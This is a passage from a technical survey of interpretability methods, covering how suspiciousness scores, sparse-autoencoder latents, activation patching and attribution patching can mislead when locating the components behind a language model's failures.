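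The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation because ablation removes more from a latent the more active it is. Suppose an activation is 0 in half the runs and 2 in the others, and the output is its square divided by 4. Ablation changes nothing in the first half. In the second, it lowers the activation by 2 where the gradient is 1, so the first-order effect is −2 in those runs and −1 on average across all runs. The probe multiplies the average edit, −1, by a slope of 0.5, which gives −0.5. Steering applies the same edit in every run, so the covariance is zero.

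### How large the errors were in four language models

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on four older open models, using SAE latents from one layer of each. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, finding the last letter of a word, and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and a separate 1,755 to measure effects. Each pair in the table consists of a latent and the task FDFI selected it for.

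| Measure | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Attribution as a share of the probe's slope, median | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Ablations whose sign the gradient predicted | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations whose sign the probe predicted | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

The typical probe overstated the effect of a small steering edit by a factor of more than 20. Noise in the slopes explains only part of this, because in simulations where the true slope equaled the attribution, the median share was between 7% and 23%, well above what the models showed. The slope and the attribution had opposite signs in 22% to 36% of pairs. Noise could explain this, since it happened even more often in the simulations. Among the 141 pairs where both were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

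The probe scored worse than a coin toss in the ablation tests because the study counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe reads only the last position of the prompt, where many of the selected latents are never active, so it often predicted that ablating them would do nothing. When Guo and colleagues gave the probe averages over all prompt positions, this problem nearly disappeared. The new probes still typically overstated the attribution by a factor of about 3 to 18, and differed from it in sign in 16% to 54% of pairs.

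Attribution also predicted the effects of small steering changes almost perfectly, but this is a weak test because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change. Larger steps are more informative. When the researchers steered each latent by its highest recorded activation, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size in 4% to 24% of pairs. At five times that amount, the share of pairs with such a difference rose to between 65% and 74%.

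For fault localization, the ranking matters more than the size of the predicted effect. Guo and colleagues checked how often each method's top-ranked latent was the one with the strongest steering response, across 28 combinations of model and task. With a small step, attribution succeeded in all 28, FDFI in 4 and the probe's slope in 2, while random choice would average 3.3. At the highest recorded activation, the counts were 16, 3 and 1. All the latents compared had already passed FDFI's selection, so the comparison shows that FDFI's order within the group was uninformative, but it doesn't show that FDFI was useless for choosing the group.

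A separate test covered statistics that more closely resemble suspiciousness scores. The researchers chose sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and ablated them on other prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than sets chosen by correlation or by a rank test in all 28 combinations, and than sets chosen by differences in average activation in 24. They also had a larger average effect than FDFI's sets in 23, but that advantage could be due to the particular tasks in the study. The test favored attribution because attribution selects latents for the same effect that the test measures.

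None of the tasks involved misaligned behavior. Each had a single correct answer whose probability the researchers could measure without a grader. The experiments also measured only how much each latent affects the answer, and a latent with a large effect may not be responsible for the model's mistakes.

### What it would take for suspiciousness scores to identify causes

Suspiciousness scores use even less information than the statistics Guo and colleagues tested, because they reduce each activation to active or inactive and each output to pass or fail. The two identical neurons have the same spectrum at any shared threshold, so every formula gives them equal scores.

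More generally, suppose two models have the same activations and outputs on all recorded runs but respond differently to an edit. A grader would give both models the same labels, so all their spectra and scores would match. Guo and colleagues state their result for labels that are a linear function of the output plus noise, which doesn't describe pass or fail labels exactly. This argument doesn't need that assumption, because the same outputs get the same labels.

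Scores can still be evidence about causes. A component that causes most failures and rarely runs harmlessly will usually score well, and a ranking can be an easy way to choose what to test. But we need a further assumption to conclude from a score that a component is a cause.

If the output is a linear function of the activations, and the recorded activations vary in every direction, a regression on all the components at once will recover their effects. Scoring each component separately also requires that component to be uncorrelated with the others. But a transformer's outputs are nonlinear, and its components are likely to be correlated because they respond to overlapping aspects of the same text.

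A researcher could also assume that all the important confounders have been measured, as the adjusted scores in debugging do. They could then match prompts by topic, length and type of request, and calculate a suspiciousness score within each group. That would remove the most obvious false leads, but the researcher couldn't tell from the same data whether an unmeasured confounder remains.

Randomization removes the need for either assumption. A researcher could ablate a random selection of components in each run and compare the failure rates with and without each ablation. Because the selection is random, features of the prompt can't confound the comparison. The counts would look like an ordinary spectrum, with "ablated" in place of "active", and the arithmetic would be the same as in fault localization, but the data would come from interventions. The researcher could use the same runs to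 test every component, but if each run ablated a random 1% of the components, 2,000 runs would include only about 20 ablations of any particular one, so only large effects would stand out.

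## What does polysemanticity do to a suspiciousness ranking?

A suspiciousness score is computed as if each component had a single function. That is reasonable for a program statement, which performs the same operation every time it runs. But a neuron in a language model may respond to harmful requests in one run and to dates in another, and it is recorded as active in both. A neuron that causes failures can therefore rank low if it is also active for unrelated reasons in many passing runs. Ranking sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents instead solves only part of the problem.

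### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects the model's behavior on each of the unrelated concepts it responds to. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

Their explanation is superposition, the overlap of feature directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern form of the idea to earlier work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks they trained. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. It kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but kept all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon, when each was absent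 from 90% of the inputs.

Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as cos 72°, or 0.31, on each of its neighbors. The network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero. But an absent feature registers 0.62 if both its neighbors are present, and 0.31 remains after the subtraction. This is uncommon when features are rare, so the extra storage is worth the occasional error.

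Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can form even in a network with enough neurons for every feature. Polysemantic neurons affect a suspiciousness ranking in the same way whether or not superposition causes them.

### Diluted and spread-out causes

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, all because of a harmful feature that is present only in those runs. We can compare two models that store this feature differently.

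In the first model, one neuron carries the harmful feature but also responds to dates, which appear in 400 passing runs. In the second, the harmful feature slightly raises the activations of ten neurons, and later layers add those activations together. Each of the ten neurons crosses the activity threshold in 15 failing runs and, because of interference from other features, in 15 passing runs. Both models also have a harmless neuron that responds to a topic word common in the failing prompts.

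| Neuron | ef | ep | nf | np | Ochiai | Tarantula | DStar | Op |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful feature and dates | 50 | 400 | 0 | 550 | 0.333 | 0.704 | 6.25 | 49.6 |
| One of the ten neurons | 15 | 15 | 35 | 935 | 0.387 | 0.950 | 4.50 | 15.0 |
| Topic word | 40 | 10 | 10 | 940 | 0.800 | 0.987 | 80.00 | 40.0 |

In the first model, the dates lower the neuron's Ochiai score, which would be 1.000 without them and 0.745 if they appeared in 40 passing runs instead of 400. The score therefore depends on how often the passing prompts mention dates, which has nothing to do with the harm. The harmful feature was absent from those 400 runs, so relabeling them as failures would be a mistake, even though the high ep may look like coincidental correctness.

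Op ranks this neuron above the topic neuron, but if this neuron were inactive in one failing run, its score would drop to 48.6, below the 49.0 of any component that is always active.

In the second model, all four formulas rank the topic neuron above each of the ten neurons that matter. Selecting the top k neurons as a group, as DeepFault does, wouldn't help much, because it still scores each neuron separately. Ablating neurons one at a time could also miss the ten that matter, because each provides only a tenth of the signal.

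### The case for ranking SAE latents

An SAE latent corresponds to a direction in the activations, so it can combine ten neurons or separate two features that share a neuron. If an SAE had a latent for exactly the harmful feature, that latent would have ef = 50 and ep = 0 in both models, and an Ochiai score of 1.000.

Latents tend to be more specific than neurons, and some have strong effects individually. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three small chat models that use a narrow stock vocabulary when asked open-ended questions, such as what fascinates them. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, tends to talk about consciousness and reality. They ranked each model's latents by how much higher their average activation was in answers with the stock vocabulary than in other answers. This ranking is observational and doesn't need an activity threshold.

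They then steered each model away from its top-ranked latent. The share of answers using the stock vocabulary fell from 93% to 9% in Qwen, from 100% to 17% in Gemma-2-2B and from 97% to 40% in Llama-3.1-8B. When they steered Llama toward its latent, the vocabulary appeared in 50% to 80% of its answers about recipes, engines and flat tires, where it normally never appeared. Most of the text stayed fluent.

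In all three models, a statistical ranking put a latent with a large causal effect at the top. But the behavior was a choice of words, which is probably easier to connect to one latent than deception would be. The steering was also very strong. In Qwen, the added vector was nearly two-thirds as long as the average residual stream vector.

### Splitting and absorption

These advantages depend on the SAE having a latent that matches the harmful feature. Larger SAEs often replace one latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting). *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models this as a partition, in which each input that activated the original latent activates exactly one of its replacements. So with one reading per run, the replacements' ef values add up to the original's ef, and their ep values add up to its ep.

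Suppose a latent with ef = 50 and ep = 0 splits evenly into five. Each new latent has ef = 10 and ep = 0, so its Ochiai score is √(10/50), or 0.447. An equal split into two would be enough to lower the score to 0.707, below the topic neuron's 0.800. Each new latent's Tarantula score would still be 1.000, but the Op score would fall from 50 to 10 in the five-way split.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that divides "starts with L" between two latents, one for lowercase l and one for capital L. It also describes a less obvious problem called feature absorption. In another SAE for the same model, a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" is active on most such tokens but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" is active instead, and its direction includes a "starts with S" component. Ablating the "short" latent strongly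 reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from this latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption happens because training rewards an SAE for using few latents at a time. The word "short" always starts with S, so one latent can represent both the word and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a setting where one feature implies another, and they found it in every language model SAE they tested.

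Suppose the harmful feature is false medical advice, and 12 of the 50 failing runs contain false advice about vaccines. If a vaccine-specific latent absorbs the general one in those runs, the general latent's ef falls from 50 to 38 and its nf rises to 12. Its Ochiai score is still 0.872, but its Op score is 38, below every component that is always active. The vaccine latent has ef = 12 and an Ochiai score of 0.490. Someone reading the ranking might dismiss it as a topic latent, although it carries the harmful feature in those 12 runs.

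Absorption can also improve a ranking. If a latent for false medical advice absorbs a harmless latent for medicine in general, the harmless one becomes inactive in the failing runs, so its score drops.

The rate of absorption depends on how sparse the SAE is. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured it with the same first-letter task. Absorption affected 22% to 32% of the tokens tested in wide SAEs with 20 to 40 latents active at a time, and at most 2.4% in SAEs with 160 or more active latents. But Chanin and colleagues found that latents in less sparse SAEs tend to be active on more unrelated tokens, which brings back dilution.

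Latents can also be unstable for other reasons. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a prompt makes some latents inactive. The pattern was similar in SAEs designed to reduce absorption, so absorption probably isn't the main explanation. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining an SAE with a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of its latents, and rare ones are the least stable. A feature behind an uncommon failure is likely to be rare, so its latent may be among the least stable.

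### A real ranking with a topic word at the top

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) looked for SAE latents associated with failure in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. The model read sentences in which one named person gives something to another, and had to name the recipient. It failed on 61 of 300 prompts.

Of the 24,576 latents, the one most strongly associated with failure was active in 42 failing runs and 3 passing ones. Its Ochiai score works out to 0.80, the same as the invented topic neuron's. Its automatically generated label is about cryptographic keys. It was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these and on 19 of the other 255.

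Ablating the latent on those 45 prompts reduced the number of correct answers from three to two. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the latent correlates with failure but is not a sufficient cause of it. When they generated new prompts with five different random seeds, the model still failed on 75% to 93% of the prompts about keys, but this latent came first in only one of the five rankings. The top 100 SAE latents predicted failure no better than the raw residual stream did, with an ROC-AUC of 0.927 compared with 0.929.

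Yet the word "keys" does seem to make the model fail, so something that responds to it must contribute to the failure. The next nine latents in the ranking were almost as strongly associated with failure as the first, and the ablation removed only the first. Several of them might share the effect, as the ten neurons do in the invented example.

### Latents that matter together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen latents, labeled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder, individually and together. They used three open-ended questions and three practical tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. Steering away from any one latent at moderate strength left the practical answers intact, but steering away from all three produced answers with a normal layout and meaningless codes in place of content. A strict test for such codes flagged 7 of 72 answers. Five other sets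 of three latents, chosen to give a combined change of about the same size, produced none in 360 answers.

They conclude that the three latents can substitute for one another individually but are jointly necessary for meaningful content. If so, testing a ranking's top latents one at a time could wrongly rule out all of them, because the others compensate for the one being tested.

The evidence for this is mixed. Steering away from three latents at once is a larger change than steering away from one, and the difference in results is less clear when the changes are the same size. In Qwen, steering twice as hard away from the philosophy latent alone produced the codes in 1 of 90 answers, which isn't clearly different from 7 of 72. In Llama, steering away from three latents damaged 20.8% of the practical answers, while an equally large change along one latent damaged 12.5%, which isn't a clear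 difference either. The unrelated sets in Qwen also caused a lot of other damage.

There is another problem with calling these latents necessary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose them because they are more active on open-ended questions than on practical tasks, so the model may hardly use them when writing a soup recipe. Steering subtracts the same amount whether or not a latent is active, and can push the model into states it would never reach on its own.

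### Labels describe when a latent is active

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the text on which it is most active, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this text can be a poor guide to what the latent does. Without steering, Qwen denied having thoughts or feelings, or made a similar disclaimer, in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Steering strongly away from the latent labeled AI self-disclaimer lowered this rate to 3.1%, as expected from the label. But steering strongly toward the latent also lowered the rate, to zero. At half that strength, a contemplative style replaced many of the disclaimers, although only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition.

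A similar latent in Gemma gave a cleaner result. Steering away from it reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share of answers written as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as before. A search through Qwen's 50 top-ranked latents found no further clear case, so we don't know how often labels mislead in this way.

Suspiciousness scores have the same limitation because they also depend only on when a latent is active. A high score and a sinister label can come from the same failing runs, so the label adds little independent evidence that the latent causes the failures.

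### Latents that have the right direction but never activate

An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds. A latent's direction can match a feature even if that feature doesn't activate the latent. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model whose true features were known. The model had eight dimensions for 32 features and represented 22 of the features well. For each of the 22, Bal found the latent with the closest direction and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was at least 0.90 (1 is a perfect match). Bal then presented each feature by itself and checked whether its matching latent became active.

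In a good SAE, all 22 features counted as recovered, but two of the matching latents never activated when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. Bal calls such latents causally inert. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 3 of 18 recovered features had inert latents. The abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77% of recovered features, but this comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 matches, most of which missed the 0.90 cutoff.

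The two inert matches in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999. In both cases, the toy model had stored two features as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had one latent for the whole line. The encoder passes only positive values, so the latent was active for one feature and never for the other. Steering the latent in the negative direction still produced the second feature. In one case, this moved the intended output 310 times as much as the other outputs.

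If the second feature were the harmful one, this latent would have ef = 0 and an Ochiai score of zero, even though steering along its direction would control the behavior. Latents that never activate can therefore produce false negatives but not false positives, because they can't score highly.

It's unclear how often this happens in language models. Bal tested 83 concepts on a GPT-2 SAE, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, even with the cutoff lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven latents was inert. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so some latents may be polysemantic too.

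### Scoring groups of components

Scoring latents in groups could help with spreading, splitting and absorption, but it requires a rule for when a group counts as active. If the group of five split latents counts as active whenever at least one of them is, it has ef = 50 and ep = 0 and regains the original score of 1.000. The same rule combines the general medical latent with the vaccine latent.

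It works less well for the ten neurons. If they cross the threshold independently, at least one crosses it in about 49 failing runs and about 140 passing ones, for an Ochiai score of 0.50. Requiring at least two to cross it gives about 43 failing runs and 10 passing ones, for a score of 0.83, just above the topic neuron's. Adding the ten activations before applying a threshold, as the later layers do, would give about 0.95 if the interference is normally distributed.

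Debugging methods for multiple faults don't transfer easily to this case. Abreu's method requires at least one member of a set to be active in each failing run. The ten neurons all stay below the threshold in about 2.8% of failing runs, so the chance that they meet this requirement in all 50 failing runs is 24%. The method suits faults that can each cause a failure alone, but here the failure depends on a sum. Feyzi and Parsa's search for statements that jointly predict failure is closer to what we need.

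Any such search has to avoid checking every group, since a model with 100,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴³ groups of ten.

Chanin and colleagues used a shortcut called k-sparse probing. They fit a regression on all the latents with a penalty on large weights, keep the k latents with the largest weights, and fit a new regression on those alone. Using two latents instead of one clearly improved detection of the letter L, which revealed the split between lowercase and capital letters. Researchers could use the same method to predict failures, but with 100,000 weights and only 50 failing runs, they would need to test the result on other runs. The penalty also tends to keep one of several similar components and drop the rest, so the group could be incomplete.

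Researchers could also group neurons without using the pass or fail labels, for example by how often they are active together. In the 1,000 runs, two of the ten neurons would both be active about five times, compared with about once for two unrelated neurons that are active equally often. But if all 100,000 neurons were active that often, more than ten million unrelated pairs would be active together at least five times by chance. Researchers could use far more text, since it wouldn't need grading, but the harmful feature would have to appear in it often enough to produce a detectable pattern. SAEs face the same difficulty, because each latent is in effect a weighted group of neurons learned without labels.

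## What do activation patching and its approximations measure, and when do they mislead?

Activation patching directly tests what a model would have done if one neuron had behaved differently, which recorded runs can't show. It replaces the neuron's value with its value from another run. Researchers usually treat the result as the true effect when they check methods that need less compute. But the result depends on where the replacement value comes from, and patching can miss components that matter and pick out ones that normally don't.

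### Swapping one activation between two runs

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the standard procedure. Applied to a model that sometimes agrees to harmful requests, it would go like this:

1. Choose two similar prompts, one that leads to a failure and one that doesn't.
2. Choose a number, M, that measures the behavior in the output.
3. Run the model on the passing prompt and save its activations.
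4. Run it on the failing prompt and record M.
5. Run the failing prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value. Later layers recompute as usual.
6. Record the change in M, and repeat step 5 for every other component.

If a is the component's activation in the failing run and a′ is the saved one, then

effect = M(a′) − M(a),

with everything before the component left as it was in the failing run.

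Suppose M is the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry" at the start of the answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. M is 2.0 in the failing run and −3.0 in the passing run. One neuron's activation is 4 in the failing run and 1 in the passing run. When we overwrite the 4 with the 1, M falls to 0.5. The effect is −1.5, which is 30% of the 5-point gap between the runs.

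### Producing a failure or preventing it

The copy can go in either direction, and the two directions test different things. Copying a component from the failing run into the passing one tests whether it suffices to produce the failure. Copying from the passing run into the failing one tests whether the failure needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and they stress that the two aren't mirror images. The difference shows when two components, A and B, contribute to the same failure:

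| How the failure arises | Copy A from failing run to passing run | Copy A from passing run to failing run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B must both be present | Still passes | Failure stops |
| Either A or B is enough | Failure appears | Still fails |

Someone who tries only one direction will therefore miss both components in one of these cases. The directions are also easy to mix up. The main text of *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), agrees with this account, but the caption of the accompanying figure reverses the two directions.

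Patching and ablation can give different effects for the same component. If a component adds β times its activation to M, and its activation is a in the run we patch and a′ in the other run, then patching changes M by β × (a′ − a), while ablating to zero changes it by −β × a. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that neither effect bounds the other in general. With β = 1, a component whose activation is 5 in both runs has a patching effect of zero and an ablation effect of −5. If its activation is instead 0 in the run we patch and 5 in the other, the patching effect is 5 and the ablation effect is zero.

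### The contrast decides what patching can find

Activation patching only finds components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from the same prompt in Italian shows where the model keeps track of the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Components that only register that the answer should be a place have the same activations in the second comparison, so patching them has no effect, however much the answer depends on them.

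The choice of passing prompt therefore matters for misaligned behavior. If the failing prompt asks for a poison recipe and the passing prompt asks for a cake recipe, patching will find everything that distinguishes poison from cake. A better passing prompt keeps the dangerous request but changes the wording slightly so that the model refuses. Patching between a failing and a passing answer to the same prompt, the most natural pair, gives no information about the prompt's tokens because their activations are identical in both runs.

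Pairs of whole answers raise a different problem, because their words may not line up. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score answers during training), compares the preferred and rejected answers in the training data. These answers may differ in length, so the library copies activations position by position until the shorter one ends. If the tenth word of one answer has nothing to do with the tenth word of the other, the patch mixes unrelated information.

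Patching results also depend on how the output is measured. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 27% to 73%, depending on the starting point. A pass or fail label is even cruder. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such measures can make a real contributor look irrelevant because it doesn't cross the threshold alone, or attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to cross it. They prefer logit differences for exploration, though these can mislead as well. In the example above, a patch that just broke the model might bring M close to zero, which would close 40% of the gap.

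### Patching when the model writes a whole answer

Most patching studies measure the next token, but a deceptive or harmful answer may only be recognizable after several sentences. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) used a version of patching that works on complete answers. The study gave Qwen3 models checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas or writing a certain number of words, with their reasoning mode on and off. On 10% to 20% of prompts, the models followed the instructions in only one of the two modes.

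For a sample of these cases, Senthil Kumar copied the output of one layer's attention or MLP block from the passing mode into the failing mode at every prompt token. The model then wrote an answer from scratch, and a program checked it. In 52% of 156 failures on instructions that require exact form, such as avoiding commas, at least one patch fixed the answer, compared with 31% of 59 failures on instructions that require planning.

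These patches showed that information from the prompt could fix many failures, but not where that information was. In the cases that at least one patch fixed, about 77% of patches worked, regardless of layer, so Senthil Kumar doesn't claim to have found a decisive component. Some of these answers may also have been so close to passing that almost any disturbance would have made them pass. Copying activations from an unrelated prompt would help check this. Because the patches affected only the prompt's tokens, they also couldn't fix anything that went wrong while the model was reasoning.

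Senthil Kumar's models always chose the most probable token, so one answer per patch was enough. With random sampling, a researcher would have to compare failure rates. Distinguishing a 40% failure rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 answers in each condition (with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). Testing 10,000 neurons one at a time would therefore take about 4 million answers.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

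Even for a single token, patching 10,000 neurons on 100 prompts takes a million runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate. Write δ = a′ − a for the change in the activation, and imagine making the change gradually, so that the activation is a + tδ as t goes from 0 to 1. The rate at which M starts to change is ∇M · δ, where ∇M is the gradient of M at the original activation. If M kept changing at that rate all the way, the total effect would be

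effect ≈ ∇M · δ.

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. Each pair of prompts also needs two forward passes, so 100 pairs take 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes instead of a million patched runs.

In the earlier example, δ is 1 − 4 = −3. If M rises by 0.4 for each unit of the neuron's activation, the estimate is −1.2, compared with a true effect of −1.5. The missing part comes from curvature, meaning that the rate itself changes along the way. Taylor's theorem gives the next term:

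effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of M. If H is −0.06 here, the extra term is ½ × (−0.06) × 9 = −0.27, and the corrected estimate is −1.47.

### When the gradient estimate goes wrong

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of attribution patching's error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's curvature alone gave errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

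They computed the second-order term for the whole network instead. They also tried splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. In the name task, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi used, the model names the recipient of an object.

| Model and task | Attribution | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
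|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well on some tasks but barely helps on factual recall, where the errors were largest before correction. In Pythia, a single step overshot and doubled the error. A single step can also miss an effect entirely if there is a threshold later in the network. Suppose M is max(0, x − 2.5) and the patch raises x from 1 to 5. The true effect is 2.5, but the gradient and curvature at x = 1 are both zero, so the corrected estimate is zero. Four steps of size 1 would give an estimate of 2.

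Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In the neuron example it is 0.27 / 1.2, or about 0.23. On Pythia, flagging every component above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In one successful case, a GPT-2 attention head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

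However, the correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, whereas patching that component takes one forward pass. Once a researcher has a short list of doubtful components, patching them seems simpler.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a few components account for most of the error in attribution patching, and that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. They patched 256 neurons per layer, some of them as a sample, and shifted all the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computation to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. But it does little to improve a ranking, because adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order. Their other method, which learns a separate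 correction for each component from earlier prompts, can change the ranking. It reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion.

Attribution's reliability can also differ sharply between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by substituting synonyms or swapping "left" and "right", and compared attribution with full patching on selected layers. The Pearson correlation between the two methods was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089, no better than chance, for π0.5.

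The worst errors in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions. In four layers, attribution estimated effects close to zero or slightly positive where full patching measured strongly negative ones. Leaving these instructions out raised the Pearson correlation only to 0.097, so they don't account for the poor agreement. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference is responsible, so researchers who rely on attribution should check its estimates by patching a sample of components in the same model, on the same kind of prompt.

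### Mutation-based fault localization

Mutation-based debugging techniques intervene on a program by rerunning its tests on many slightly altered copies, called mutants. The Metallaxis method treats a mutant that changes a test's result as if it were a component active in that test, and scores each mutant with an ordinary formula such as Ochiai. Each part of the program gets the highest score among its mutants.

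MUSE, another method, relies on the idea that changing faulty code will sometimes fix a failing test, while changing correct code will mostly break passing ones. It averages this quantity over a component's mutants:

(failing tests fixed / F) − α × (passing tests broken / P),

where α balances the two shares. This would be a useful way to score ablations too. Suppose there are 100 failing runs and 900 passing ones, and α is 1. An ablation that fixes 40 failures and breaks 9 passing runs scores 0.39. One that fixes 60 but breaks 540 scores zero, because it does as much damage as good.

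In *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023) built deepmufl, a version of the method for neural networks. It makes changes such as halving a neuron's weights, deleting a layer or replacing an activation function, and it ranks the layers without retraining the network. On 109 bugs from Stack Overflow, deepmufl with the MUSE formula ranked a buggy layer first in 53, compared with 30 for the best existing tool tested.

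In 80 of the 109 bugs, the programmer had chosen the wrong activation function, and deepmufl found 41 of these. The others were mostly wrong layer settings and missing or unnecessary layers. These design mistakes have a definite location, and a mutation can sometimes repair them. In one example, the mutant that replaces the last layer's activation function also fixes the bug. Mistakes in the training data are outside deepmufl's scope, and misaligned behavior is more likely to come from training than from a badly chosen activation function. A layer is also a much larger target than a neuron, and the network in that example has only two layers.

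### When other components make up for the loss

Removing a component can have a small effect because other components compensate, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers ablated a whole attention layer, another partly took over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up 0.3.

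They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Some of it involves no other component at all. Before the output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, which makes everything else count for more. If S′ is the factor after ablation, then

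change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it causes normalization to scale the remaining 9.5 up by 2% (S/S′ = 1.02), the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair.

The best-known case is GPT-2's circuit for the name task, in which three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating single heads in the intact model is also a poor way to find the backups, separating them from the other heads with an ROC-AUC of only 0.60. Attribution patching reached 0.65.

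Gong and colleagues removed the first three heads, then measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew. This raised the ROC-AUC to 0.94. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.40. So the method depends on already knowing the main components, which nobody knows for a model that deceives.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components push against the main signal all the time and push less when it is ablated, rather than switching on after the damage. They tested this in four models that judged statements true or false, by setting the one or two main neurons to a series of values. The contributions of 68 out of 81 downstream directions changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Lines fitted at three values predicted the contributions at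 values in between fairly well.

This changes how to interpret a small ablation effect. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the output and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1. Removing the neuron lowers the output by 3, which is its net contribution in the normal model, so ablation measures it correctly. If instead a previously idle backup adds 1 when the neuron is removed, the neuron's normal contribution is 4 and ablation understates it. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from the name task and from directions chosen for their link to words about truth and falsity, so their explanation may not cover every case.

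Their work also shows how arbitrary zero ablation can be. They express each replacement value as a dose, on a scale where 1 is the neuron's normal value on a prompt, −1 is its value on the opposite prompt and 0 is halfway between. If a neuron's activation is 2 on a true statement and 6 on the matching false one, setting it to zero is a dose of 2 for the true statement, which doubles the signal it was supposed to remove. For the false statement it is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its size.

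### Activations that never occur naturally

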